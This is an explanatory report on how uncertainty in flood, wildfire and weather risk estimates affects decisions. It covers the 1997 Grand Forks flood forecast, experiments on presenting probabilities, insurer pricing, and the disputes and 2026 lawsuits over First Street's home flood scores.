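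| Leave the house alone | $0 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Raise it 5.5 feet, the federal minimum | $145,000 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Raise it 8.8 feet | $152,000 | 0.59 | 22% |

The difference between 0.68 and 0.59 is $27,000. Most of the cost comes from lifting the house at all, so the last 3.3 feet add only about $7,000, but they bring most of the benefit.

Uncertainty about the flood curve and the discount rate raises the expected damage for much the same reason as uncertainty about depth does. Plausible flood curves extend further above the best-fitting curve than below it, so their average gives higher floods than the best-fitting curve does. If the discount rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, $1,000 of damage in 30 years is worth an average of $357 today, compared with $301 if the rate is certain to be 4%.

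However, the two calculations differ in more than their treatment of uncertainty. The first assumes that the house will last 30 years, and the second assumes 61 on average. At a 4% discount rate, using a fixed lifetime of 61 years instead of 30 would raise the calculated damage by about 30%. Some of the new advice therefore comes from the higher central estimate of the lifetime.

The net gain could also easily disappear, because the expected benefit of raising the house 8.8 feet is only 1.16 times the cost. A builder's bill 16% higher than planned would cancel it. Zarekarizi and colleagues used building costs from Louisiana and treated them as certain. They also left out climate change, which could make raising the house more worthwhile, and flood insurance, which gives the owner another option.

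### Grand Forks, 1997

On 27 February 1997, the National Weather Service forecast that the Red River at East Grand Forks, Minnesota, across from Grand Forks, North Dakota, would peak at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet with a normal amount. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. The cities added a three-foot buffer to the higher figure and prepared for 52 feet, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003).

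A blizzard on 5 and 6 April brought more precipitation than normal. The National Weather Service then removed the reference to normal precipitation from its bulletins, but kept repeating the figure of 49 feet until 13 April while it assessed the new snow. It forecast 50 feet on 14 April, up to 52 feet on the evening of the 17th and 54 feet on the evening of the 18th, when levees were already failing on both sides of the river. The water peaked at 54.35 feet. Losses in the two cities came to about $3.6 billion, though the National Research Council attributes no deaths in the area to the flood.

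People had read the outlook in incompatible ways. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a page from the university textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes the policy researcher Roger Pielke's interviews with local decision-makers. Some took 47.5 to 49 feet as a range, some took 49 as a maximum, and others thought the river would reach exactly 49. The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the National Weather Service's assessment of the flood, shows that the river equaled or exceeded the higher figure in that year's outlook in six of the 12 years with an outlook, including 1997.

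The agency could have given a rough probability without a new model. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* covers its past outlooks for East Grand Forks in 11 earlier years. In one of them, 1989, the river rose more than three feet above the higher figure, which suggests roughly a 9% chance that the three-foot buffer would be too small. With $3.6 billion at stake, a 9% chance of losing it all is an expected loss of about $330 million. Nobody knew in March how large the losses would be, but a much smaller figure would still have justified asking what another few feet of levee would cost, or which districts to save first. Upstream, Fargo gave up certain streets to protect the rest of the city, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything.

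Eleven years of errors would still have been a poor guide to this flood, because much of the 1997 error had a cause that arises only at extreme levels. Forecasters use a rating curve, based on past measurements, to convert the flow of water into a height. The forecast flow was beyond the end of the curve, so the software extended the curve automatically, without an explicit warning. The extension did not account for the effects of the river's very gentle slope and of the bridges between the two cities. A learned model can also return an ordinary-looking number for a flood more extreme than any in its training data.

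The dispute over responsibility lasted for years. "We relied on that prediction," East Grand Forks mayor Lynn Stauss recalled in MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007), adding that residents would have prepared better if forecasters had been more precise or had stressed the uncertainty. The Weather Service replied that it had never presented the 49-foot prediction as completely reliable. Forecasters had generally included words of caution but no numerical measure of uncertainty.

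People also argued about the US Army Corps of Engineers' rating curve, which differed from the official one and turned out to be more accurate. The Corps answered that its curve was a draft for a levee design, and that it had no reason to trust the draft over the official curve until the river passed the 1979 record.

Pielke argued that local officials, not forecasters, should decide how much risk a community takes. The National Research Council found that the single number had in practice shifted that decision from the city to the Weather Service. This seems the fairest reading, though city officials contributed to the shift by wanting one number. The officials could not choose a level of risk without knowing the odds, and the forecasters did not know they were choosing one for the city.

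A range might not have saved the city. When the agency's survey team asked users what they wanted, some preferred a single best estimate, some wanted a range only if it was narrow, and others said they would use only the highest value. The early outlook did help the Corps obtain $8 million for flood-fighting before the thaw.

### Why the cheapest insurer may have the worst estimate

An insurer that treats its risk estimates as exact can lose money even if they are right on average. Suppose many similar houses each have expected claims of $2,000 a year. One insurer knows this and charges $2,000. A second charges whatever its noisy model estimates, which is $1,500 for half the houses and $2,500 for the other half. Customers choose the cheaper quote, so the second insurer gets only the houses it underprices and loses an average of $500 a year on each.

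Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. It also affects insurers with equally good information. If both companies had the noisy model, with independent errors, the lower of the two quotes would average $1,750, which is $250 too low. With four such companies, the lowest quote would average about $440 too low.

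The second insurer could stop its losses by adding $500 to every quote, but then homeowners would pay for its uncertainty, and it would quote $3,000 for half the houses. It could also stop selling in places where its estimates are poor, which would leave homeowners there with one fewer insurer to choose from.

Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?*, looked for this behaviour in California, where insurers must file their pricing methods with the state. They used the filings and a commercial estimate of the risk to each property to reconstruct how six large insurers classified and priced wildfire risk. Green (2026), in *Why some insurers are using imprecise methods for risk analysis*, reports a sample of about 100,000 households. Some insurers distinguished between individual properties or small grid cells, while others used one rating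 for a much larger area. A ZIP code average acts like a noisy estimate because most houses in the area can have a risk far from the average, even when the average itself is correct.

The insurer with the most detailed ratings charged average prices that rose in step with the estimated cost of wildfire. In dangerous areas, insurers with coarser ratings charged more than the estimated risk seemed to justify, or did not sell policies. A company might do this if it feared attracting customers whom its rivals would charge more.

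The team could not see which company insured which house, so it could not measure actual losses from the winner's curse. Instead, it simulated a market in which customers chose insurers mainly on price. Customers of insurers with coarse ratings had substantially higher expected losses than customers of the insurer with the most detailed ratings, even when switching companies was costly. In another model, unequal information raised the average price of insurance. Where regulators kept prices down, the less-informed companies left the riskiest areas.

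This evidence fits the winner's curse, but it depends on the property-level estimates being close to the truth. Commercial ratings for the same address often conflict, and a detailed rating can be as noisy as a coarse one. An insurer that bought a more detailed model and trusted it completely could underprice a different set of houses. Boomhower himself told Green that the wildfire insurance industry "hasn't converged on a single model". Fowlie stressed in LAist's *There's another reason for high home insurance rates* that the study covers only wildfire and that other pressures also raise premiums.

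### When the range makes no difference

Uncertainty has no effect on a decision if every plausible value leads to the same action. A household with a 10% threshold for protecting its home should protect it whether the chance of a flood is 15% or 40%, and paying for a better estimate would waste money.

The household can calculate how much a better estimate is worth. Suppose two equally credible models give it a 5% and a 25% chance of a flood. The average is 15%, so it should spend the $2,000 on protection. If it could first find out which model was right, it would do nothing in the 5% case, at an expected cost of $1,000, and spend the $2,000 in the 25% case. The average cost would be $1,500, so finding out is worth up to $500. If the models gave 14% and 16%, the average would be the same, but finding out would be worth nothing because the household would buy protection either way.

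The answer to a yes-or-no choice often stays the same across a wide range of estimates. The best levee height or insurance price is more sensitive, because almost any change in the estimate shifts it a little. Even for choices like these, doing nothing can be best across the whole range. When Zarekarizi and colleagues repeated their analysis for 1,000 hypothetical houses with uncertainty included, they found that about 23% were best left unraised. Leaving out the uncertainty never increased the recommended height, so the owners of those houses would have received the same advice based on single numbers.

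## Do people decide better when they are shown the uncertainty?

A probability can improve a decision only if people understand it and act on it. In most laboratory experiments on this question, people decided better with a probability than with a single number, but the gains were often modest. In one experiment about a rare event, giving people the probability made their decisions much worse. None of the experiments below used a machine-learning hazard model, and most of the participants were students.

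### Salting the roads

*A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006) used a game in which players decided whether to protect roads from ice. Players without special training earned more on average and took less risk when they knew how uncertain each day's temperature forecast was.

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation from Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington, reports several experiments based on this game. In the main one, 304 students each made 120 decisions. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worth the money, on average, when the chance of freezing was above about 17% ($1,000 divided by $6,000). Players who made the best decisions could win about $5 to $10 in real money.

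Everyone saw a forecast temperature, and one group saw only that. The other groups also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or a computer's advice on whether to salt. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F in one half of the game and 6.5°F in the other.

The table shows the results for players who had the better forecasts first. Avoidable cost is how much more a decision cost, on average, than the best choice. LeClerc calculated it from the probabilities, so luck does not affect it.

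| What players saw | Avoidable cost, better forecasts | Avoidable cost, worse forecasts | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Probabilities in either form cut the avoidable cost by about a third. One likely reason is that they showed players when the risk of freezing rose. The forecast temperatures were the same in both halves of the game, but larger forecast errors in one half made freezing more likely, so salting every night became the best policy. Players who saw only a temperature had to learn this from penalties.

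The advantage disappeared among players who had the worse forecasts first. All four groups then performed about equally well, even after the forecasts improved. LeClerc suggests that these players lost trust in the forecasts and did not regain it.

In this experiment, players who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more, though no group trusted them much. Trust fell when the errors grew, and there was no statistically significant evidence that seeing probabilities reduced the drop.

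Few players worked out the threshold. Of the 155 who saw a percentage or a frequency, only two described anything like dividing the cost by the loss. Those who reported using a percentage cut-off put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the best value. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, players who saw percentages left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for players who saw only a temperature.

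They still did better overall, partly because they wasted less salt on nights below the threshold. Mistakes just above the threshold also cost little. When the chance of freezing is 20%, leaving the roads unsalted costs an average of $1,200, which is $200 more than salting them.

### Why players ignored good advice

The computer recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%, so nobody could have improved on its advice in the long run. Yet players who received this advice showed no statistically significant improvement over players who saw only a temperature. On average, they followed it for three nights and then stopped.

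False alarms may explain this. In the half of the game with better forecasts, the computer recommended salt on 42 of 60 nights, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those 42. A low threshold inevitably produces many false alarms, but a player who has just wasted $1,000 several times may not recognize that they are inevitable.

In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc taught some players the arithmetic behind the advice and told others that it would pay off in the long run, as with repeated coin tosses. Neither explanation reduced the average cost or raised trust. Still, players who received the advice without an explanation made somewhat fewer mistakes near the threshold than players with no advice.

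A third experiment, with 178 students, combined the advice with a probability. Decisions cost $87 less on average with advice and a percentage than with a temperature alone, and $67 less with advice and a frequency. But no group in this experiment saw a probability without advice, so the result doesn't show whether the advice added anything.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to warn less often. LeClerc tested this on 388 students with a penalty of $5,000, which raised the best threshold to 20%. The computer recommended salt when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to costs, trust or how often students followed the advice. Keeping it at 20% and also showing students the probability of freezing reduced the avoidable cost from about $130 to $71 per decision, and students followed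 the advice more often.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, conclude that very high and very low rates of false alarms both lead to worse decisions. But they tested a narrow range. The most cautious computer was wrong in 68% of its recommendations to salt roads and the least cautious in 53%, so the experiment provides little evidence about warning systems that are usually right.

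The computer in this game is the closest thing in these experiments to an AI risk product. Like many such products, it gave users a recommendation without the probability behind it, but it followed a fixed rule instead of learning from data.

### A rare cold night

LeClerc also tested a danger that players faced only once. In this version of the game, played by 294 students, ordinary salt stopped working at 0°F. A special salt cost $2,000 and worked at any temperature, and a player without it on a night of 0°F or below paid a $12,000 penalty. On one night late in the first month, the chance of a temperature that low was 10%, 17%, 24% or 31%, depending on the group.

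Some players saw only the expected temperature, which ranged from 6°F for the lowest chance to 2°F for the highest. Others also saw the chance as a percentage. A third group saw a comparison with a typical winter night, such as "the odds are 9.5 times greater". The table shows the share of players who bought the special salt.

| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature only | Temperature and percentage | Temperature and comparison of odds |
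| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

The percentage discouraged people from protecting the roads. An expected low of 3°F seems close to zero, but a 24% chance can sound like something that probably won't happen. On the other nights, when the danger was ordinary frost, the best decisions again came from players who saw percentages.

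LeClerc also applies the 17% threshold to the special salt, and so regards the 41% who bought it at a 10% chance as overcautious. The stated costs don't support this. At an expected 6°F the roads needed salt anyway, so the special salt cost only $1,000 extra. Ordinary salt would have cost $1,000 plus a 10% chance of losing $12,000. That averages $2,200, compared with $2,000 for the special salt. The special salt was the cheaper choice at all four levels, so showing people the percentages looks even more harmful than LeClerc reports.

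A comparison of odds can still mislead, because a 9.5-fold increase from one in 10,000 leaves the odds below one in 1,000, which may not justify doing anything. The experiment is also small, with about 24 people in each cell of the table and one decision from each person. But floods and hurricanes are more like this night than like routine frost, so the result is worth testing in a larger experiment.

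### When the forecast changes

Forecasters often hesitate to revise a forecast because they fear that people will trust them less. In October 2016, forecasters in western Washington kept a public warning of extraordinary winds in place after their model had sharply reduced the probability of such winds. The storm weakened and moved out to sea, and the forecast was widely criticized. Burgeno (2022) uses this case to introduce four experiments on whether the fear is justified, in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*.

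Participants advised schools on whether to close for snow. They saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday. In the first three experiments, Burgeno kept the changes and errors similar in size, and found that an error reduced trust more than a change between the two forecasts did.

The fourth experiment used forecasts based on a real storm from February 2017, and 398 students made 130 decisions each. They lost two points for closing a school and six points for keeping it open when at least six inches of snow fell. All the students saw the predicted snow depth, and half also saw the chance of at least six inches.

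Each inch of error in Tuesday's forecast raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. Each inch of change from Monday to Tuesday reduced those odds by about 7%, so revising the forecast slightly increased trust. When Burgeno asked students for their own estimates, they gave Tuesday's forecast about ten times as much weight as Monday's. They also expected a wider range of outcomes when the two forecasts differed.

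The increase in trust may be specific to this storm. Most of the revisions were upwards, and the snow often turned out even deeper, so students may have trusted the forecasts more because the upward trend continued. Students also made better decisions when forecasts changed, but large changes tended to come with a high chance of heavy snow, which made closing the school an easier choice.

Showing people probabilities helped a little. It raised trust, slightly reduced the damage done by errors, and improved the average decision by about 0.06 points. For comparison, players lost two points for closing a school. Over the whole game, the improvement added up to about eight points, or 25 cents of the cash bonus.

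Bank staff and home buyers may instead face two sources that disagree. Burgeno describes an earlier experiment in which people received snow forecasts from two forecasters at once. Disagreement between the forecasters didn't significantly reduce people's trust. They weighted the two forecasts about equally and made more cautious decisions, which suggests that conflicting ratings could help someone who would otherwise rely on one.

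### Graphs, maps and the hurricane cone

Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts*, compared four ways of presenting the same uncertainty. They asked 138 people to choose a ship for a crossing that might be icy. A small ship cost £1,000 but could only break ice up to one metre thick, and thicker ice would add £8,000 in spoiled vegetables. A large ship cost £5,000 and could get through the thicker ice.

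The participants saw the chance of thick ice in words, as a spaghetti plot of ten forecast lines, as a shaded fan or as a row of box plots. The format made no consistent difference to which ship they chose, but it did affect how much uncertainty they perceived. When the chance of thick ice was 30%, the average gap between the thinnest and thickest ice they expected was 1.60 metres with the spaghetti plot, 1.48 with the box plots, 1.38 with the fan and 1.18 with words. Some of this variation is reasonable, since the spaghetti plot showed the most extreme forecasts and the fan and box plots left them out. But that doesn't explain the difference between the fan and the box plots, which showed exactly the same percentiles.

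Academics and forecasters chose the better ship slightly more often than other people, an average of 1.81 times out of three compared with 1.67. Choosing at random would average 1.5. Even the small difference between the groups is doubtful, because Mulder and colleagues counted the large ship as the better choice only when the chance of thick ice was above 56%, while the stated costs put that threshold at 50%. At a 50% chance, the expected cost of the small ship is £1,000 plus half of £8,000, or £5,000, the same as the large one. One of the three forecasts was for exactly 50%, so neither ship was the better choice in that case.

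The study left forecasts without uncertainty out of its analysis, so it shows only that these four formats worked about equally well. Participants had no money at stake and never learned how thick the ice was. The result is consistent with those from the road-salting game, where percentages and frequencies also led to similar decisions.

Maps are easier to misread. Some readers think the hurricane cone widens because the storm is growing, when it widens because the forecast error is growing, and some treat its edge as a safe boundary. In *Multiple Hazard Uncertainty Visualization Challenges and Paths Forward*, Padilla, Dryhurst and colleagues (2021) report that every available way of showing a hurricane's path causes some misunderstanding. They also warn against showing too much. A typhoon struck the Philippines during the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, and they count 54 uncertainties that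 a complete display of the two hazards would have to include.

Showing graded levels of risk instead of a sharp boundary has mixed effects. Mulder and colleagues cite a study of tornado maps in which a plain warning area caused the most fear and protective action overall, but maps with graded probabilities produced a stronger response where the risk was highest. They also cite a wildfire study in which the type of map hardly mattered when people had plenty of time. Under time pressure, people in that study decided best with a map of several coloured zones and worst with a probability in words or a single boundary.

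### When forecasters doubt their own model

*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) tested how people respond when forecasters give a verbal judgement of how good the model is alongside a probability. In two online experiments with 90 people each, participants decided whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000, and a freezing night without them cost $6,000. The forecast was a pile of dots along a temperature scale. The first experiment used 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance.

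Participants first saw the dots alone and took more risk than was best. They then saw the same dots with a note that the forecasters had high, medium or low confidence. They sent blankets more readily when the stated confidence was lower. With low confidence they were more cautious than the dots alone would justify, which makes sense if the true range is wider than the dots show. Nobody can tell how much extra caution was right, because "low confidence" doesn't specify how much wider the range is.

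Individual responses varied widely around the average. In the first experiment, 46 of the 90 participants barely changed their decisions, while 17 changed them drastically. The second experiment also varied how widely the dots spread, and the spread affected decisions more than the confidence note did. Depending on the spread, between 32% and 41% of participants took more risk with a low-confidence note than with no note.

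Everyone saw the dots without a note first, so practice may explain some of the difference between having a note and not having one. Practice doesn't affect the comparison between high, medium and low confidence, because participants saw those in random order.

### Does uncertainty confuse people, lower trust or delay action?

The scientists interviewed in New Zealand feared both confusion and a loss of trust.

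Evidence suggests that wording greatly affects how well people understand risks. In *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025) examined 17 reviews of research on risk communication, 12 of them about health. Bar charts and icon arrays helped people understand risks. Numbers worked better than words such as "likely", and combining the two may work best. The reviews contained little about box plots and plume plots, although climate scientists regularly use both.

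Experts have trouble with probabilities too. In a study of breast-cancer screening that Padilla and colleagues cite, 79% of gynaecologists misjudged a patient's chance of having cancer when given the information as percentages. After they learned to convert the percentages into frequencies, 87% answered correctly.

People also misunderstand what a percentage refers to. They may think a 30% chance of rain means rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. One review that Craig and colleagues summarise found that people often think the risk is greatest at the end of the forecast period. The same review concluded that the public can understand forecast probabilities if forecasters explain them carefully. For floods, Burgeno cites experiments in which people understood the danger better from a probability than from a phrase such as "10-year flood".

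Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues reviewed research on communicating epistemic uncertainty in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019). They found that the research was limited, that admitting such uncertainty does not necessarily put audiences off, and that the effect varies between people and formats. This is consistent with an online experiment by LeClerc on 784 visitors to a weather blog, in which some saw a single projection of future warming and sea level and others also saw a range. The range raised average trust on a six-point scale from 3.62 to 3.82 for temperature and from 3.52 to 3.77 for sea level.

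In the alpaca experiments, people trusted a forecast less when its makers had low confidence in it, which is a reasonable response to a poor forecast. A wider spread of dots had almost no effect on trust.

Trust is also a poor guide to what people will do. In the false-alarm experiment, players trusted the computer slightly more when its advice was based on a threshold of a 40% chance of freezing than when it used the best threshold of 20%, but they followed its advice less often. In the alpaca experiments, the spread of the dots changed people's decisions but not their trust. People's choice of ship stayed the same even when the ice graphs changed how much uncertainty they saw. Surveys that measure only whether users like or trust a product will miss such differences.

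None of these experiments measured delay. Participants had to choose between acting and not acting, whereas an emergency manager can usually wait for the next forecast. Waiting is sometimes wise because later forecasts tend to be more accurate, but it can be disastrous if it leaves too little time to evacuate. The closest evidence about delay comes from the rare cold night, when seeing a percentage led most players not to take the extra precaution.

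### From students to emergencies

The road-salting students knew every cost, made the same decision up to 120 times and saw the result each morning. A real road manager, an electricity company or an insurer works in somewhat similar conditions, so the results may carry over to them fairly well. A family deciding whether to leave home before a hurricane may never have faced that choice, and can't easily put a price on the consequences.

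Advice alone often fails in real emergencies too. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders when Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". Before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, about two-thirds of people in New York's most exposed areas stayed. Some people stay for reasons that no forecast can change, such as having no car or nowhere to go, so a percentage would not necessarily have persuaded them.

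People facing real hazards may also tolerate false alarms better than players do. The students stopped following the computer's advice after about three nights, but field research that LeClerc cites suggests that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. A game that repeats false alarms every few minutes probably exaggerates their effect.

Joslyn's laboratory produced most of the favourable results here, so they need more replication by other groups. The probabilities it showed people were also better calibrated than many real ones. LeClerc generated temperatures to match the stated chances, and Burgeno adjusted some of the snow forecasts until they were calibrated. Probabilities from an overconfident learned model would likely help people less.

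## How did risk scores for homes come to be used beyond what they could support?

American home buyers can look up a flood score from 1 to 10 for any address in the country. First Street, the New York company that calculates the scores, grew out of a nonprofit that wanted to make climate risk easy to understand. In 2026 Nebraska and Florida sued the company, alleging that the scores mislead buyers and hurt homeowners.

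### How an address gets its score

First Street Foundation produces its flood score by feeding the results of climate models into physics-based simulations, including a hydraulic model of where the water goes. For its *First National Flood Risk Assessment*, it simulated floods from rivers, rain and the sea, tracked the depth of the water in squares 3 metres wide, and calculated the probability of flooding at each building. Wildfire scores come from a similar process. *The Construction of Probabilistic Wildfire Risk Estimates for Individual Real Estate Parcels* (2022) describes random simulations that estimate how likely each 30-metre square is to burn.

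Two parts of the system learn from data more directly. First Street uses past insurance claims to relate flood depth to damage, according to its *Flood damages explained*, and its wildfire model includes an automated calibration step. Neither affects the flood score, so the case is mainly evidence about how people publish and use a score rather than about machine learning. But a learned model could produce the same kind of score, and a buyer would have no way to tell which kind of model it came from.

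First Street's *How is my Flood Factor calculated?* says the score depends on the chance that at least an inch of water will reach the outside of the building within 30 years, and on how deep the water might get. A home with less than a 0.2% chance in every year analysed scores 1. A home with a 26% chance over 30 years (1% a year) scores at least 4, one with an 80% chance at least 5, and one with a 99% chance at least 6.

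These are minimum scores, and a home at risk of deeper water can score higher. In First Street's example, a home with a 47% chance of flooding scores 6. A home with a 99% chance of shallow water could also score 6, so a buyer can't work out the probability from the score. The score also doesn't account for floor height, so a house on tall piers and a house on a concrete slab get the same score if they face the same flooding.

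### From a public service to the property listings

The scores became public in 2020. They cover 30 years because, according to the science magazine Eos, that is the typical length of a mortgage. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the Association of State Floodplain Managers warned in June 2020 against relying on the data alone for decisions about a single parcel of land. The American Flood Coalition advised against using the data to set insurance rates. Both groups thought the data could complement FEMA's official flood maps.

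Property websites nevertheless brought the scores to people making that kind of decision. Redfin shows the flood score for every property, and Realtor.com also adopted First Street's scores. Zillow agreed to add them in September 2024 and put them beside facts such as the price and number of bedrooms. Connecticut's insurance department partnered with First Street to offer residents free assessments, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026).

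First Street was meanwhile becoming a business. In 2024 the nonprofit transferred its models to a licensing company and sold that company to the for-profit First Street, which raised $46 million that year. It lists Bank of America, the mortgage company Fannie Mae and the insurer Allstate among its clients. In June 2026 the financial data company MSCI agreed to buy it for $120 million, and the purchase has since closed. Nebraska alleges that the free scores advertise the paid data, and that First Street has a financial interest in making risks look large. That incentive is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone adjusted the model to exaggerate risks.

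Nebraska uses Zillow's sales figures as evidence that the scores hurt sellers. Of the homes listed in June 2024, 52% of those at high risk of flooding had sold by March 2025, compared with 71% of those at low risk. These figures don't isolate the effect of the scores. The homes were listed three months before Zillow agreed to show the scores, though other sites already did. Zillow also found a gap in every year since 2018, two years before the scores became public. Buyers may avoid a house by a river because they can see the river, or because of the cost of flood insurance. The scores could explain why the gap has widened in recent years, but so could rising insurance costs.

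In November 2025 Zillow stopped showing the scores on its listings but kept a link to First Street's website. The change followed objections from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, whose database estate agents use to share details of homes for sale. Redfin reaffirmed that it would continue to display the scores.

### What 40 dry years can prove

Art Carter, the head of the California listing service, said in December 2025 that the service was suspicious of First Street's figures because they gave homes in whole neighbourhoods a 50% chance of flooding that year and a 99% chance within five years. Some of these areas had not flooded in the previous 40 to 50 years.

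Whether a long dry spell counts against a rating depends on the rating. The table assumes that the chance of a flood stays the same from year to year:

| Chance of a flood each year | Chance of 40 dry years | Chance of 50 dry years | Chance of a flood in the next 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 92% | 90% | 6% |
| 1% | 67% | 61% | 26% |
| 5% | 13% | 8% | 79% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 96% |
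| 50% | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a quadrillion | almost 100% |

The argument is very strong for the homes that Carter described, because a home with a 50% chance of flooding each year would practically never stay dry for 40 years. Only a drastic recent change, such as a new road embankment that diverts water, could make the rating consistent with the record.

A home in the 100-year flood zone can need flood insurance even if it has never flooded. With a 1% chance of flooding each year, it has about a 60% chance of staying dry for 50 years.

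Between these extremes, a dry record is useful but not decisive. Suppose two equally credible models put the yearly chance of a flood at 1% and 5%. Fifty dry years are about eight times as likely under the first model, so the second model's credibility falls from 50% to about 11%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by credibility, falls from 3% to about 1.5% a year.

A neighbourhood that has never flooded may be only slightly stronger evidence against its flood-risk scores than a single house that has never flooded. If 100 homes each have a 2% yearly chance of flooding and flood independently, we would expect 80 floods in 40 years, so a record of none would be strong evidence that the 2% estimate is too high. But if the homes all flood in the same storms, there is a 45% chance that none of them floods in that time.

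The record can also be misleading. First Street counts an inch of water against an outside wall as a flood, but an owner may not notice it or may not call it one. People whose scores look wrong are also more likely to complain. Among a million homes that each have a 1% chance of flooding every year, about 600,000 would stay dry for 50 years, so a journalist could find many owners who doubt their scores even if the model were perfect.

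### What Nebraska alleges

Nebraska filed its suit on 27 August 2026 under two consumer protection laws. The state asks the court to stop the alleged deception, impose penalties and order refunds. Its central claim is that First Street induced people to rely on flawed models without telling them about the models' limits. The Nebraska Attorney General accepts that every prediction model contains errors and disclaims any "duty of absolute accuracy".

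Nebraska's complaint sensibly focuses on whether what First Street told the public matched what it knew about its scores. A court can judge that much more easily than it can decide whether a flood score of 9 is correct, because nobody can observe the true probability of a flood. Accuracy still matters to the case, since Nebraska also calls the models "fundamentally flawed" and alleges that First Street leaves known mistakes uncorrected.

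First Street gave the Haldane family's home in Asheville, North Carolina, a flood score of 10, and the family had trouble selling it. The home had stayed dry during Hurricane Helene, when floods destroyed houses all over the city, and some neighbouring homes on lower ground had lower scores. After a local news outlet took an interest, First Street reportedly wrote to the family that the home lay in an area of "known limitation within our model" and that it had "reduced confidence" in the result. It then removed the rating.

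The removal shows only that First Street doubted the rating, though Nebraska treats it as an admission that the rating was inaccurate. For a claim about undisclosed limits, that doubt matters more than inaccuracy would, because First Street apparently knew that the model was weak in this area and still displayed a 10 without any caveat.

Nebraska also cites a February 2026 study by Dominick Dusseau and two colleagues, who compared seven flood models with federal insurance claims. By the complaint's account, First Street's damage estimates were about twice as high as the claims supported, and it expected 1.38 times as many properties to flood. Three other companies' models came within 4% of past losses, though this would be weaker evidence of their accuracy if those companies tuned their models to the same claims. Small floods also often lead to no claim. Even so, the comparison is better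 evidence of a general bias than any number of individual complaints. The study also uses the test that First Street's chief executive, Matthew Eby, recommended when he defended the company against the study of Los Angeles flood maps.

Nebraska also argues that buyers who read "peer-reviewed" under a First Street score will rely on it because they think scientists have checked the score for that house, when at most scientists have reviewed the methods. A February 2023 press release called the company's wind model peer-reviewed, but the paper on it did not appear in a journal until August.

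Some of the other allegations are weak:

- **A home in Omaha.** Redfin showed a score of 6 and a 74% chance of flooding over 30 years. Nebraska calls this inconsistent, because First Street's rules give at least a 6 to homes with a 99% chance. The rule doesn't work in reverse. A home can score 6 with a lower chance, as First Street's own 47% example shows.
- **Disagreement with FEMA.** In South Sioux City, First Street rates 1,461 properties as having a major flood risk or worse, while FEMA puts 91 in its high-risk zone. The two measure different things. First Street includes flooding from heavy rain and expected changes in the climate, so a large gap doesn't show which is wrong.
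- **Insurance premiums.** Nebraska blames the scores for some of the rise in the cost of home insurance, and points out that premiums in the state nearly doubled between 2007 and 2020. The scores only became public in 2020. The complaint also identifies no insurer that used a First Street score to set a premium in Nebraska.

### First Street's defence and the risk of silence

First Street's help page *How do I know if my Flood Factor score is accurate?* argues that without free access to flood information, more Americans will unknowingly be at risk. In its answers to common questions, First Street tells users to consult qualified professionals and to use the scores together with FEMA's maps. It also explains that small differences in elevation can give neighbours different risks, and that a home that has never flooded can still be in danger.

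These are reasonable points, and the first is easy to forget when reading about owners who lost a sale. A buyer who walked away from a house because its risk was overstated suffered little harm. A buyer who was warned off a house that really does flood may have avoided a serious loss, but such a case is unlikely to reach a newspaper or a court.

First Street puts its caveats in a separate help article, which does little for a buyer who never opens it. Nebraska's complaint is about the page that a buyer reaches from a listing, where the scores appear beside claims that the information is "transparent, unbiased, and peer-reviewed". In the road-salting experiments, students used uncertainty information that appeared next to the forecast, but the experiments didn't test whether they would look for it elsewhere.

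The complaint alleges that First Street presents "concrete scores, rather than probabilistic scores". According to First Street's *Flood Factor probabilities*, the company does give the probability of flooding, both in a single year and over several years. But these probabilities describe random variation in the weather as the model simulates it. They leave out the epistemic uncertainty about the model, which is what First Street admitted to the Haldanes. If a home's estimated chance of flooding is 74%, the buyer needs to know whether the range around that estimate is 70% to 78% or 10% to 95%.

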